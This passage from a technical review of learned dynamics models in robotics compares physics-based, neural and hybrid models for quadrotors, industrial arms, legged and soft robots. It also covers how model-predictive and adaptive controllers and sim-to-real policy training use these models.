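With training data from all speeds, the hybrid of BEM and the network had 66% lower error than BEM alone and 24% lower error than the network alone. Adding the crude quadratic model to the network instead did not help. With training data from low speeds only, adding the quadratic model cut the network's error by about a third, and adding BEM cut it by more than half. The network alone was less accurate than BEM alone in this case, although its error had been less than half of BEM's when it was trained on all speeds.

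The physics-based model was much less useful for predicting torque. BEM had an average error of 0.074 N·m, while always predicting zero torque gave 0.029 N·m. After training on slow flight, the network alone had an error of 0.006 N·m and the BEM hybrid 0.021 N·m. The hybrid probably did worse because its network had to correct BEM's torque errors at speeds not covered in training.

Bauersfeld and colleagues also simulated the test flights with each model and compared the simulated paths with the real ones. On an ellipse flown at an average of 15 m/s, the position error was 0.86 m with the quadratic model, 0.37 m with BEM, 0.35 m with the network and 0.29 m with the hybrid. On the slowest flight, at 1.7 m/s, the polynomial model's error was 0.043 m, against 0.059 m for the hybrid. The polynomial model also takes about 1 microsecond to evaluate, while BEM and the network take about 100 microseconds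 each, so the hybrid is hard to justify for slow flight.

Several later systems use the NeuroBEM dataset, some to estimate forces and others to predict them. *Neural Moving Horizon Estimation for Robust Flight Control* (2022) compares its method with NeuroBEM on 13 unseen flights. That method infers a force from the motion it has already caused, which is easier than predicting it. *Differentiable Physics-Informed Adaptive Koopman Control for Stable Flight under Unknown Disturbances* (2025) also uses the dataset to compare force estimators. The learned model in *HDVIO* (2023), a drone navigation system, predicts forces from thrust and gyroscope readings alone. It beat BEM but not NeuroBEM, which uses the full state. HDVIO's successor, *HDVIO2.0* (2025), also beat BEM clearly.

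*PI-WAN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses wind with a network trained on flight histories, using a loss that includes physical principles. It reports better predictions than its baselines in unfamiliar conditions, in simulation and in real flights. The clearest progress since NeuroBEM has therefore been in using fewer measurements and handling wind.

### Industrial arms

*Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (Seabourne and Cicirello, 2026) compared inverse models on a public benchmark recorded from a six-joint KUKA KR300 industrial robot. The training set covers 67 minutes and the test set 6 minutes, both sampled at 10 Hz. The test set consists of six separate trajectories on the same robot and was not designed to test extrapolation.

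Their score, R², is the share of the variation in torque that a model explains, averaged over the joints:

| Model | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Dissipative Lagrangian network | 88.8% |
| Plain feedforward network | 88.1% |
| Lagrangian network with an unconstrained force network | 74.4% |
| Linear model from classical identification | 62.0% |
| Lagrangian network without dissipation | 57.5% |

The dissipative network is a deep Lagrangian network, as described earlier, with an added friction force

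−D(q, q') q'

where D is always positive definite, so the force can only remove energy. For the KUKA, the researchers added a second friction term that switches sign almost instantly when a joint reverses, as Coulomb friction does.

The 0.7-point lead over the plain network is too small to mean much, especially because each score is an average of only three training runs. The lead over the unconstrained version is much larger, but part of it may come from the extra Coulomb term.

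The networks were most needed for friction, which was harder to capture in a short equation than the rest of the robot's mechanics. When Seabourne and Cicirello replaced the trained model's networks for mass and potential energy with simple polynomials, R² fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. When they also replaced the friction network with Coulomb and viscous terms, R² fell to 81.5%.

### When a physical constraint is wrong

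The Lagrangian network without dissipation did worse than the linear model because it cannot represent friction. For a single joint, it predicts

τ = M(q) q'' + ½ (dM/dq) q'² + dV/dq

The model uses only the square of velocity, so it predicts the same torque whether the joint is moving up or down. Suppose the true friction is 0.45 N·m at 1 rad/s, as in the earlier example. At a given angle and that steady speed, the arm needs 0.45 N·m more torque than gravity alone requires on the way up and 0.45 N·m less on the way down. The best compromise is to predict the gravity torque alone, which is off by 0.45 N·m in both directions.

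If the recordings contain only upward motion, the model learns the friction as part of the potential energy V. It then fits those recordings perfectly, but its torque predictions for downward motion are off by 0.9 N·m, twice the error of a model that ignores friction. A plain network can learn the torques for both directions if the recordings include both.

Even a tiny violation of a model's physical assumptions can make long predictions less accurate. Seabourne and Cicirello simulated a double pendulum with 5% of its realistic friction, which made the friction torque about 50,000 times smaller than the gravity torque. Even this little friction removed the frictionless Lagrangian network's advantage over a black-box network. At realistic friction, the frictionless network's predictions were half a turn off after an average of 1.59 s, compared with 3.28 s for the black box and 4.16 s for the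 dissipative network.

Wrongly assuming no friction reduced accuracy less on a real double pendulum, where the networks had only five training recordings of 11.7 s each. The frictionless network's predictions stayed accurate for 1.51 s, compared with 1.48 s for the black box and 1.75 s for the dissipative network. With so little data, the correct parts of the physics seem to have made up for the missing friction.

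Trinh, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Newtonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks*, found similarly mixed results on a MABI MAX 100, a six-joint industrial robot weighing about 1,250 kg. They moved its joints along sums of sine waves and used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, so the test conditions stayed close to the training conditions. They estimated torque from the motor currents. This estimate includes torque lost to friction between the motor and the joint, so the model has to account for that friction.

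The *Newtonian network* calculates the rigid-body torques from the manufacturer's parameters and uses a network only for friction. The table below averages the errors over groups of joints, with each joint's torque scaled to between −1 and 1.

| Model | Joints 1–4 | Joints 5–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics with fitted viscous friction | 0.575 | 0.645 |
| Newtonian network | 0.042 | 0.302 |
| General Lagrangian network + friction network | 0.056 | 0.292 |
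| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.072 | 0.286 |
| Deep Lagrangian network | 0.091 | 0.293 |
| Feedforward network | 0.107 | 0.315 |
| General Lagrangian network | 0.130 | 0.286 |

The general Lagrangian network learns the whole Lagrangian as a single function, unlike the deep Lagrangian network. Neither has a friction term. Adding a friction network to the general Lagrangian network cut its error by more than half on the first four joints, which carry the most weight and have large friction forces. But the deep Lagrangian network beat the plain feedforward network on five of the six joints even without a friction term. A model with a wrong constraint can therefore predict worse than one with no constraint, but it can also predict better if the rest of its structure is right.

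The Newtonian network did best on the first four joints because it started from the most accurate physics and used a network to model what that physics left out. The comparison is less fair to the physics-only model, because Trinh and colleagues kept the manufacturer's inertial parameters fixed and fitted only viscous friction. A carefully identified rigid-body model with a better friction curve might have come much closer to the Newtonian network's accuracy.

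### Four coefficients against a neural network

Networks did much worse in Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*. The robot has four legs with 12 hydraulic joints and weighs over 300 kg. The researchers recorded 20 seconds of walking at 1,000 samples per second and fitted this model of the next torque:

τ_next = (1 − k₂) τ + k₁R² (q_d − q) − k₃R² q' + impact term

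Here τ is the current torque, q_d is the target angle, and R is the radius of the sprocket that drives the joint. The impact term, with coefficient k₄, acts only when the current torque points away from the target, which can happen when a foot hits the ground.

In tests on five further walks, one at a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s and four at 1.0 m/s, the model's average error ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 N·m. The best network, a recurrent type called a GRU, had errors of 27.4 to 42.1 N·m on the same walks. The LSTM and the feedforward network had larger errors.

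The model contains less physics than its derivation suggests. It starts from an equation for a hydraulic cylinder, with ten physical constants such as the stiffness and density of the oil. The researchers replaced all of these with fitted coefficients. They also replaced the piston's actual movement with its distance from the target, which brings the position controller into the model. Without the impact term, the torque moves a fraction k₂ of the way at each step towards

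[k₁R² (q_d − q) − k₃R² q'] / k₂

This is the spring-and-damper rule from the single-joint arm, followed by a lag. The equation has a sensible form based on physics, with every number in it estimated from data.

That shape was a large advantage with only 20 seconds of data, because it had just four coefficients to fit, while even the feedforward network had about 3,900 parameters. The result doesn't show whether the networks would match its accuracy with more data. The study also didn't test a baseline that repeats the last measured torque, which might have scored well because each prediction started from a torque measured a millisecond earlier.

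The difference between the networks and the four-coefficient model mattered most in simulated falls, where the networks often produced unreasonable torques and policy training broke down. The four-coefficient model kept training stable, but the researchers had not measured its accuracy under extreme forces or abrupt changes of direction.

### Soft and tendon-driven robots

For soft robots, physics can be most useful as a restriction on the learned model. In *Dynamic Shape Control of Soft Robots Enabled by Data-Driven Model Reduction*, Adibnazari, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of compressing a soft, eel-like robot into a small linear model. Their data came from a simulation with 243,789 state variables. They trained on one to three 10-second trials and tested on 37 others with different amplitudes and frequencies.

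One method, *Lagrangian operator inference*, requires the compressed state x to obey

x'' + D x' + K x = B u

with symmetric, positive definite damping and stiffness matrices D and K. The other two methods fit a linear model without this structure. In rollouts over the full 10 seconds, nearly all the models did no better than predicting that the robot would stay at rest. The exceptions were larger models with the Lagrangian structure. Repeated corrections from measurements made almost all the models more accurate, and the structured ones gave the best shape tracking in control. The study had no conventional physics-based reduced model as a baseline, so it shows the value of structure within a learned model but not whether learning beats physics.

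*Data-Driven Dynamic Modeling of a Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robot* (Hansen, Sæbø and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model of CERN's snake-like robot because an earlier physics-based model was too inaccurate to use directly in a controller. The robot has six rolling joints and four tendons, whose friction is hard to model.

The team recorded circular and random motions and validated the models on similar motions. They predicted the first two joint angles from the tendon forces and estimated the other four using fixed ratios. SINDYc, the version of SINDy for systems that take commands, achieved a fit of 67.7%. Two linear models, ARX and N4SID, achieved 44.9% and 39.1%.

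These percentages are not comparable with the R² scores for the KUKA. A fit of 67.7% means the typical error was 32.3% of the typical variation in the measurements, which corresponds to an R² of about 90%. When the team used both models for predictive control on a new, petal-shaped path, SINDYc tracked the path only slightly better than N4SID. Much of the remaining error came from the motors' difficulty producing the requested tendon forces.

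### Outside the training data

Giacomuzzo, Carli and colleagues (2023) tested extrapolation on two real arms in *A Black-Box Physics-Informed Estimator based on Gaussian Process Regression*. They modelled kinetic and potential energy with Gaussian processes, derived the torques from these energies, and added friction terms. On one of the arms, a seven-joint Franka Panda, the test motions contained a wider range of frequencies than the training motions. Their model's squared error, averaged over the joints, was 3.0% of the signal, compared with 8.3% for a standard Gaussian process and 6.4% for a version that also had friction terms but treated each joint separately.

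The test on a six-joint Mitsubishi MELFA robot covered a wider range of positions than the training data. The energy-based model again beat the other learned models, but it only matched a classical physics-based model with fitted parameters. Its main advantage over the physics-based model was that it didn't need the robot's geometry as an input.

Building physics into a model doesn't always make up for gaps in its training data. In *Dreaming Falcon* (2025), a recurrent model and a physics-informed model of a quadcopter both fitted their training data well, but both diverged in a 128-step rollout as the quadcopter went from hovering to forward flight. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few such transitions.

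Hybrids tend to extrapolate better because their physics terms keep the same form outside the training data. A correct term for gravity or propeller lift is still useful at a new position or speed, but nothing similar constrains the network's correction. The NeuroBEM hybrid was the most accurate force model in both tests, but its error rose by 64% when its training data stopped at 5 m/s. The network alone was far more accurate than BEM on the ordinary split but less accurate on the split by speed. Engineers who expect a robot to leave its training conditions should therefore reserve the fastest or widest motions for testing.

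## How does a controller use a learned model while the robot is moving?

A moving robot may need a new command every few milliseconds, so a learned model is only useful if the controller can evaluate it in that time. Calculating a torque from an inverse model takes the least computation. Searching through the predictions of a forward model, as in MPC, takes far more. The controller can also keep correcting the model as new measurements arrive, which helps the robot handle a new load or a gust of wind but can destabilise it.

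### Supplying the torque in advance

At each control step, the inverse model converts the planned motion into a torque, and feedback corrects the rest:

τ = f_inv(q_d, q_d', q_d'') + K (q_d − q) + D (q_d' − q')

Engineers call the model's share of the torque *feedforward*, because it acts before any error has appeared.

Suppose the single-joint arm moves steadily at 1 rad/s against 0.45 N·m of friction, with K at 50 N·m per radian. If the model omits friction, the feedback must supply that torque, which takes an error of 0.009 rad, or about half a degree. A learned model that predicts the friction to within 0.05 N·m cuts the error to about 0.06 degrees. But the straight-line friction model from earlier, fitted only to motion in one direction, is off by 0.5 N·m when the arm moves the other way. That would leave an error of 0.57 degrees, slightly worse than with no friction model.

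The formula above evaluates the model on the planned motion, so its torque does not depend on the measurements. A wrong model pushes the arm off its path but does not change the stability margin of a linear feedback loop. The computed-torque rule instead evaluates the model at the measured state. This is more accurate when the arm has strayed from its path, but it also brings the model's errors into the feedback loop, which is why overestimating friction, as in the earlier example, can destabilise the arm.

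Feedforward also takes the planned motion as given, so it cannot produce a different one, such as first swinging the arm away from its target when the motor is weak. Finding that motion requires a forward model and a search.

### Searching with derivatives

MPC can use a learned forward model directly, or add a learned residual to the nominal model at every predicted step. A gradient-based optimiser starts from a guess, usually the previous plan shifted forward by one step. It then calculates how a small change at each step would affect the next one:

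Δx_{k+1} ≈ A_k Δx_k + B_k Δu_k

The matrices A_k and B_k contain the model's derivatives with respect to the state and the command. With a quadratic cost and linear limits, finding the best small change to the plan becomes a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Ideally, the optimiser would apply the change, recompute the derivatives and repeat until the plan stopped improving. Controllers for fast robots often make only one such correction per control step, because a slightly worse command is better than a late one.

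This method needs derivatives that point in a useful direction. If a robot's hand is 1 cm away from a box, a slightly different push still misses the box, so the derivative of the box's position is zero and doesn't guide the optimiser towards the box. A network's derivatives can also be wrong even when its outputs are accurate. For example, if the network's error is 0.01 sin(100x), its output is never off by more than 0.01, but its derivative can be off by as much as 1.

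Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) write in *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors* that local minima often make it intractable to optimise over dynamics learned entirely from data. A common alternative is to try many plans at random, but this scales poorly with the number of commands.

### Searching by sampling

The *cross-entropy method* needs only the predicted cost of each plan, not its derivatives:

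1. Choose a mean and a variance for every command in the plan.
2. Draw N command sequences at random from the corresponding Gaussian distributions.
3. Roll out each sequence on the model and add up its cost.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
5. Replace the means and variances with those of the elites.
6. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then execute the first command of the final mean sequence.

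At the next control step, the search starts again from the shifted plan. The rollouts do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run them in parallel.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also samples and rolls out command sequences, but it keeps all of them and weights each by its cost J_i:

w_i = exp(−J_i / λ) / Σ_j exp(−J_j / λ)

MPPI's new plan is the weighted average of the candidates. Suppose three candidates start with torques of 1, 2 and 3 N·m and have costs of 4, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, their weights are about 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26, and the averaged torque is 2.2 N·m. The cross-entropy method with two elites would average 2 and 3 equally and get 2.5 N·m. Raising λ moves MPPI's plan away from the best sample and towards a plain average of all the samples. Basic MPPI keeps the sampling variance fixed, whereas the cross-entropy method usually narrows its search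 from round to round.

Both methods can fail when two different plans are good. If half of the best samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it. *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (Long, Solak and Ajoudani, 2026) avoids this by keeping several distinct plans. In the paper's simulations, an obstacle suddenly blocked the planned route of a robot swinging a rope. The robot got past it in 64% of trials when the controller kept three deliberately different plans, and in 45% when it kept one.

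*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, an influential method that combines sampling with an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. To judge a command sequence, PETS simulates copies of the robot, called particles, and assigns each particle to one of the networks. It draws every next state at random from that network's prediction and averages the reward over the particles. It then uses the cross-entropy method to improve the sequence.

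To reach comparable performance on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less data than soft actor-critic and 125 times less than PPO, both model-free methods. Averaging over networks makes one network's mistake less likely to determine the plan. But PETS penalises disagreement between networks only when some predicted outcomes have a low reward, so it does not always avoid plans with uncertain outcomes.

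### A Gaussian process on a fast quadrotor

Torrente and colleagues kept the search small enough for gradient-based MPC by learning only the errors of a simple quadrotor model. This nominal model had 13 state variables and left out air resistance. Three Gaussian processes, one for each body axis, predicted the error in the model's acceleration from the drone's velocity along that axis.

In simulation, the controller's solving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of stored data points, but accuracy barely improved beyond 20 points. With 20 points, each optimisation took about 4.1 ms, compared with 1.3 ms for the nominal model alone.

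The team then flew a real 0.8 kg drone at up to 14 m/s. A laptop ran the optimisation and sent commands by radio 50 times per second. On a circular path, the nominal model gave an average position error of 320 mm. The Gaussian process reduced this to 173 mm when trained on circular flights and to 141 mm when trained on figure-eight flights, so it also worked on a path it had not been trained on. However, a linear drag model with a few fitted coefficients reduced the error to 168 mm.

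The difference was much larger when the researchers attached a flat board that increased the drag. The table gives position errors in metres on the circle:

| Drone and speed | Nominal model | Linear drag | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0–2 m/s | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.109 |
| Standard, 8–10 m/s | 0.531 | 0.192 | 0.203 |
| With board, 0–2 m/s | 0.197 | 0.132 | 0.060 |
| With board, 6–8 m/s | 0.837 | 0.463 | 0.219 |
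| With board, 8–10 m/s | 0.912 | Crashed | 0.379 |

On the compact standard drone, most of the drag came from the rotors and grew in proportion to speed, so a linear fit was enough. The board added drag that a linear fit captured poorly. At the lowest speeds, both corrections made the standard drone less accurate. The controller used only the mean prediction of the Gaussian processes. A cautious controller could also use their variance to stay further from obstacles.

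### Model size against control rate

A larger model can predict more accurately, but a slow prediction can cancel the benefit because the robot keeps moving during the computation. At 14 m/s, a quadrotor travels 28 cm in 20 ms. Computing time acts as a delay in the feedback loop. The single-joint arm with k at 400 became unstable when the delay exceeded 32 ms, so an optimiser that took 40 ms to replace that controller's command could destabilise the arm even with a perfect model. Engineers can compensate by predicting the state at the moment the command will take effect, but this makes the controller rely even more on the model.

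Gradient-based MPC requires a lot of computation because it evaluates the model many times. A plan with 20 steps and a standard fourth-order integration method needs 80 evaluations of the model and 160 of its derivatives for a single correction. *Real-time Neural MPC* (Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier systems that used networks of 32 to about 4,000 parameters to limit this computation, even on laptop or desktop processors. One team had built an accurate, larger network but had to replace it with a small one for closed-loop control.

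Their own method takes the network out of the optimiser. Before each correction, machine-learning software calculates the network's output and derivatives at every step of the current plan, all in one batch. The optimiser then works with the local approximation

f_l(x, u) ≈ f̄ + J (Δx, Δu)

where f̄ and J are the output and derivatives at that step. The approximation is accurate only near the current plan, but a single correction needs nothing more, and its error shrinks with the square of the change in the plan. Solving the quadratic program now takes the same time for any network, although calculating f̄ and J still takes longer for a large one.

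On a small onboard computer, this allowed models over 4,000 times larger than a direct implementation could run at 50 Hz. That timing test used networks that always output zero, so it measured only computation speed. In flight experiments, learned models reduced position errors by up to 82% compared with MPC that had no network. This comparison does not show how much of the gain required a large network.

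Another option is to do the expensive calculation before the robot moves. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, learn the residual d(x) of a quadrotor model and choose a path that minimises

∫ (d(x)ᵀd(x) + λ uᵀu) dt

The path avoids states where the nominal model is badly wrong, so an ordinary controller can follow it accurately. The method adds no computation in flight, but it works only if the robot can plan its route beforehand, and it can't respond to changes in the plant along the way.

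### Updating the model in flight

A robot's dynamics can change after training, for example when it picks up a load. Retraining a whole network while the robot is moving is usually too slow, but the controller can update a few parameters. For the arm, an engineer could keep the two friction functions sgn(q') and q' fixed and let the controller re-estimate their weights τ_C and b as the gearbox warms up.

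O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, apply this idea to a quadrotor with functions that a network has learned. Neural-Fly estimates the force of the air as

f̂ = φ(x) â

where φ is a deep network that takes the drone's velocity, orientation and motor commands, and â is a short list of coefficients that depend on the wind.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions. Training fits separate coefficients for each condition but a single network φ for all of them. A second network predicts the wind condition from the output of φ, and training penalises φ when the prediction is correct. This pushes the information about the wind into the coefficients. Training also limits how sharply φ can change with its input, which helps φ generalise and supports the stability proof.

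In flight, φ stays fixed and only the coefficients change:

â' = −λ â − P φᵀ R⁻¹ (φ â − y) + P φᵀ s

Here y is the measured air force, s combines the position and velocity errors, and the matrices P and R set the speed of the updates. The first term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero, the middle term corrects errors in the predicted force, and the last term corrects tracking errors.

O'Connell and colleagues tested the controller in a wind tunnel at wind speeds of up to 12.1 m/s. Its average tracking error was 66% lower than that of a nonlinear controller without adaptation, 42% lower than that of L1 adaptive control, and 35% lower than that of incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI). L1 and INDI estimate the unknown force directly, without a model of how it depends on the drone's motion.

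Most of this advantage came from the learned functions, φ. When the researchers kept the update rule but replaced φ with a trivial basis, performance was similar to that of L1 and INDI. When a drone turns sharply, the force changes even in a steady wind. A controller that estimates only the current force has to detect that change before responding, and filtering out sensor noise adds more delay. Neural-Fly's network can predict the change from the drone's new velocity and orientation.

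Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, published in April, adapt every layer of a network, but only in a few directions. They first trained a forward model on simulated quadrotor flights. In flight, each weight matrix W becomes

W + U Σ Z Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the five strongest directions of the trained matrix and stay fixed, so only the 5 × 5 matrix Z changes. With four weight matrices, the network has 100 adjustable numbers, about 1% of its total. The method resembles low-rank fine-tuning of large language models. An onboard computer without a GPU ran both the updates and the MPC, which issued commands 100 times per second.

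The researchers then attached a payload that made a real drone 35% heavier. Adaptation reduced the position error from 0.136 to 0.107 m on a figure-eight path and from 0.134 to 0.099 m on a circle. The adapted drone climbed back to its target height within about seven seconds, while the drone without adaptation stayed too low. The experiment shows that onboard updates are feasible. It provides less evidence about whether they need a neural network, because a payload mainly changes the mass, which a classical adaptive controller can estimate as a single number. The researchers compared their method only with the same network without adaptation.

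### When adaptation destabilises the loop

Adaptive controllers had stability proofs by about 1980, but those proofs assumed a model of the right form. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed how heavily stability depended on that assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, published in full in 1985.

In their best-known example, the controller assumes a simple plant that responds to commands with a time constant of one second:

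P(s) = 2 / (s + 1)

Any positive feedback gain stabilises the modelled plant. The true plant has an extra factor of 229 / (s² + 30s + 229), which represents well-damped dynamics about 15 times faster than the modelled part. An engineer could easily miss these dynamics in slow tests. They make the closed loop unstable when the feedback gain exceeds about 17, and the loop then oscillates at about 16 rad/s.

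The adaptive controller compares the measured output y with the desired output y_m and adjusts its feedback gain k according to

k' = γ y (y − y_m)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Now hold the target constant and add a small oscillating disturbance n to the measurement. The disturbance appears in both y and y − y_m, so their product contains n², which is never negative. On average, the gain keeps rising even though the robot is tracking well. Eventually it passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable. A reference signal that oscillates near 16 rad/s can cause the same failure, because the fast dynamics delay the response so much that the controller adapts in the wrong direction.

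Control theorists responded with several changes to the update rule:

- A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is no larger than the expected noise.
- *Projection* keeps each coefficient within a range chosen in advance, such as gains well below 17.
- *Leakage* adds a term −σk, which pulls the gain back towards zero and counteracts the drift.
- *Normalisation* divides the update by the size of the signals, so that a large motion doesn't cause a sudden jump.

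L1 control, a later approach, passes the adaptive part of the command through a low-pass filter to avoid exciting fast dynamics. Each remedy has a drawback. Leakage, for example, also pulls a correct coefficient away from its true value, and a dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected. Projection needs a safe range, which depends on the dynamics that the engineer left out.

Neural-Fly builds on this work. The term −λ â in its update rule is a form of leakage. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound, without requiring persistent excitation. They also warn that updating a whole network could produce unpredictable outputs and destabilise the control loop. Altawaitan and Atanasov limit that risk by changing only 100 numbers and penalising large changes, but they give no stability proof. Their drone had an INDI controller correcting its motion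 underneath the MPC, so the flights do not show how the adaptive part would behave alone.

### Predicting objects as well as the robot

A robot that pushes a box has to predict the box's motion as well as its own. Joint sensors measure the robot's state directly, but cameras provide only images of the box, so the engineer must first decide what the model's state should be. Ai, Tian and colleagues consider this choice crucial because it determines what structure the model can use (*A review of learning-based dynamics models for robotic manipulation*, *Science Robotics*, 2025).

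| State | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Needs no object tracking | A plausible image may show impossible motion |
| Latent vector | Compact and quick to roll out | Has no fixed physical meaning |
| Particles or points | Can describe cloth, rope and dough | Needs many points, which may drift apart |
| Keypoints | Describes an object with a few locations | Needs reliable tracking and misses the rest of the shape |
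| Whole objects | Keeps each object separate | Must identify objects and assume how they can move |

*ORD-WM* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the motion of whole objects. The system finds each object in images from three depth cameras and encodes its shape. A network then predicts one rotation and one translation per object, and the system applies them to the encoded shape, so a rigid object cannot stretch or dissolve during a rollout. When the researchers instead let the network predict the next encoded state freely, the error over complete simulated trajectories rose from 4.7 to 132 mm.

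The system chooses its actions with the cross-entropy method. Weng and colleagues measured how the number of candidate plans affected a real robot arm pushing an object to within 2 cm of a target:

| Candidate plans | Success rate | Average final error | Time to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10% | 3.72 cm | 55 ms |
| 256 | 70% | 1.64 cm | 116 ms |
| 1,024 | 90% | 0.97 cm | 270 ms |

A better search was worth the extra delay for slow pushing, but a 270 ms delay before a command would be too long for a fast quadrotor. The model also has to infer mass and friction from how objects usually move, so it gives the same prediction for two boxes that look alike, even if one is much heavier. Its predictions can also show objects passing through each other.

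A model of soft objects needs a state that can represent changes in shape. *MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents objects as points and trains three specialised networks for pushing rigid objects, pushing soft objects and grasping soft objects. Another network chooses between them based on recent motion. In real experiments with a box and a soft toy, MPC with this model got closer to the target shapes and positions than MPC with a single general network. In ten simulated trials with varied objects and tools, it succeeded five times, compared with twice for a model that predicts image features.

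The learned part of a manipulation model can describe the robot instead of the object. Long and colleagues controlled the tip of an 80 cm rope with a physics-based rope model made of masses, springs and dampers, and used a recurrent network to predict how the robot arm would follow commands. During fast motions, the hand deviated from its commanded path by up to 4.6 cm on average. The network, which had 43,400 parameters and was trained on about 20 minutes of motion, predicted the hand's path over 0.75 s with an error of 0.4 cm.

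The controller simulated 81 candidate plans for each command and issued about 67 commands per second. Over three laps of a figure eight, the rope tip's average error was 2.5 cm. Without the network, the error was 23.7 cm, and the robot could no longer follow the path reliably. The rope model was the same in both cases, so the failure came from assuming that the arm would do exactly what the controller commanded.

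## How are control policies trained inside learned models?

Training a policy in a simulator also fits it to the simulator's errors. Engineers can reduce this problem by using recordings of the robot to learn part of the simulator, often just the motor model, or all of it. Learning more of the simulator can correct more kinds of error, but the recordings must then provide all the information that the replaced physics equations did.

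### Learning only the actuators

The policy for a legged robot typically chooses a target angle q_d for each joint, and a fast low-level controller converts each angle into a torque with the same spring-and-damper rule used for the single-joint arm. A simple simulator assumes that the motor delivers exactly this torque, with no delay, friction or limit.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, replaced the rule for computing joint torque with a neural network, called an *actuator network*, in a simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal. They recorded the real robot's joint motions, position targets and measured torques, and trained the network to predict the torque from the target and the recent joint states. The recent states matter because the motor responds to commands with a delay. If a joint is 0.1 rad from its target, the motor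 may have only just received the command or may have been pushing for some time, and its torque differs between the two cases.

The simulation then runs in a loop:

1. The policy reads the simulated state and outputs 12 target angles.
2. The actuator network converts the targets into torques.
3. A rigid-body simulator calculates the motion and the contact forces.

The reinforcement learning algorithm scores the motion and adjusts the policy. Evaluating the actuator network takes about half of the simulator's running time, but the real robot needs only the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), one decision takes about 25 microseconds on a single processor thread.

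A policy trained in this simulator made the real ANYmal move 25% faster than its previous record, and another trained the same way gets the robot up after a fall. The four-coefficient hydraulic model described earlier serves the same purpose, using a fitted equation instead of a network.

### Actuator models without torque sensors

Many robots cannot measure joint torque, so there is nothing to compare the network's output with. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, compare positions instead. Their network predicts a torque, a rigid-body simulator turns it into the next joint angles, and training adjusts the network until those angles match the recording. For one time step Δt, the two kinds of error are related by

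q_{t+1} − q̂_{t+1} = Δt² M(q_t)⁻¹ (τ_t − τ̂_t)

where the hats mark predictions. For the single-joint arm with 1 kg at its end and a step of 2 ms, a torque error of 1 N·m changes the predicted angle by only 0.000016 rad. A sensor error of 0.0001 rad therefore looks like a torque error of about 6 N·m, and the network needs many samples to average such noise out.

The team applied the method to PAMY2, an arm with four joints. A pair of air-powered artificial muscles pulls each joint through tendons, which adds friction and hysteresis. The data came from 2,500 random motions of two seconds each, or about 1.4 hours in total.

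For comparison, they trained the same network on torques calculated from the recorded motion. On 800 test motions, the network trained on positions had 6% less error after one step and 32% less after a full second. This is because the off-diagonal entries of the mass matrix couple the joints, so two torque errors can cancel or reinforce each other, and only a comparison of positions takes this into account. An analytical model of the muscles and tendons, with 37 fitted parameters, was much less accurate than either network.

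Schneider and colleagues trained policies with five networks, picking one at random at every simulation step, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the mistakes of any single network. The real arm then performed goal-reaching, ball-in-a-cup and table tennis with policies trained entirely in simulation. Engineers call this *zero-shot transfer* because the policy gets no further training on the robot.

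A humanoid adds the problem of contact. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, leave the simulator unchanged and learn a small correction δ to each target angle:

q_cmd = q_d + δ(recent tracking errors, recent velocities)

Fey and colleagues place the simulated robot in a recorded state, replay the recorded commands for 0.48 s, and use reinforcement learning to train a network to make corrections that reproduce the recorded joint motion. The starting state must be precise because a simulated foot has to sink slightly into the ground before the ground pushes back, and raising the robot by 2 mm cuts the supporting force by about half. If the replay starts at the wrong height, the network learns to compensate for that mistake instead of correcting the motors. The researchers therefore train a separate network to infer the correct foot position from the joint and motion sensors.

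The researchers recorded 6.5 minutes of walking on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and used the same correction to train policies for three other tasks. The comparison policies were trained in the uncorrected simulator with randomly varied robot parameters.

- **Running:** At commanded speeds of up to 2.5 m/s, both policies ran at similar speeds, but the one trained with the correction used 20% less torque. At 3.0 m/s, the comparison policy triggered the motors' overheating protection within a few seconds, while the other kept running.
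- **Force control:** When the robot pulled down on a force gauge through an elastic band, the correction reduced the force error by 43%.
- **Jumping:** After extra training for height, the comparison policy failed on landing. The policy trained with the correction jumped higher and landed stably.

Fey and colleagues used published parameters for the G1 without first fitting them to their own robot, so ordinary calibration might have achieved some of the same gains.

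The approach may also depend on the type of actuator. Schneider and colleagues tested an earlier version on PAMY2. Even after a search over 200 settings, it had much larger errors than their own network. They suggest that the approach suits electric motors because the target angle is usually close to the true angle. A muscle's pressure command does not indicate the angle in this way.

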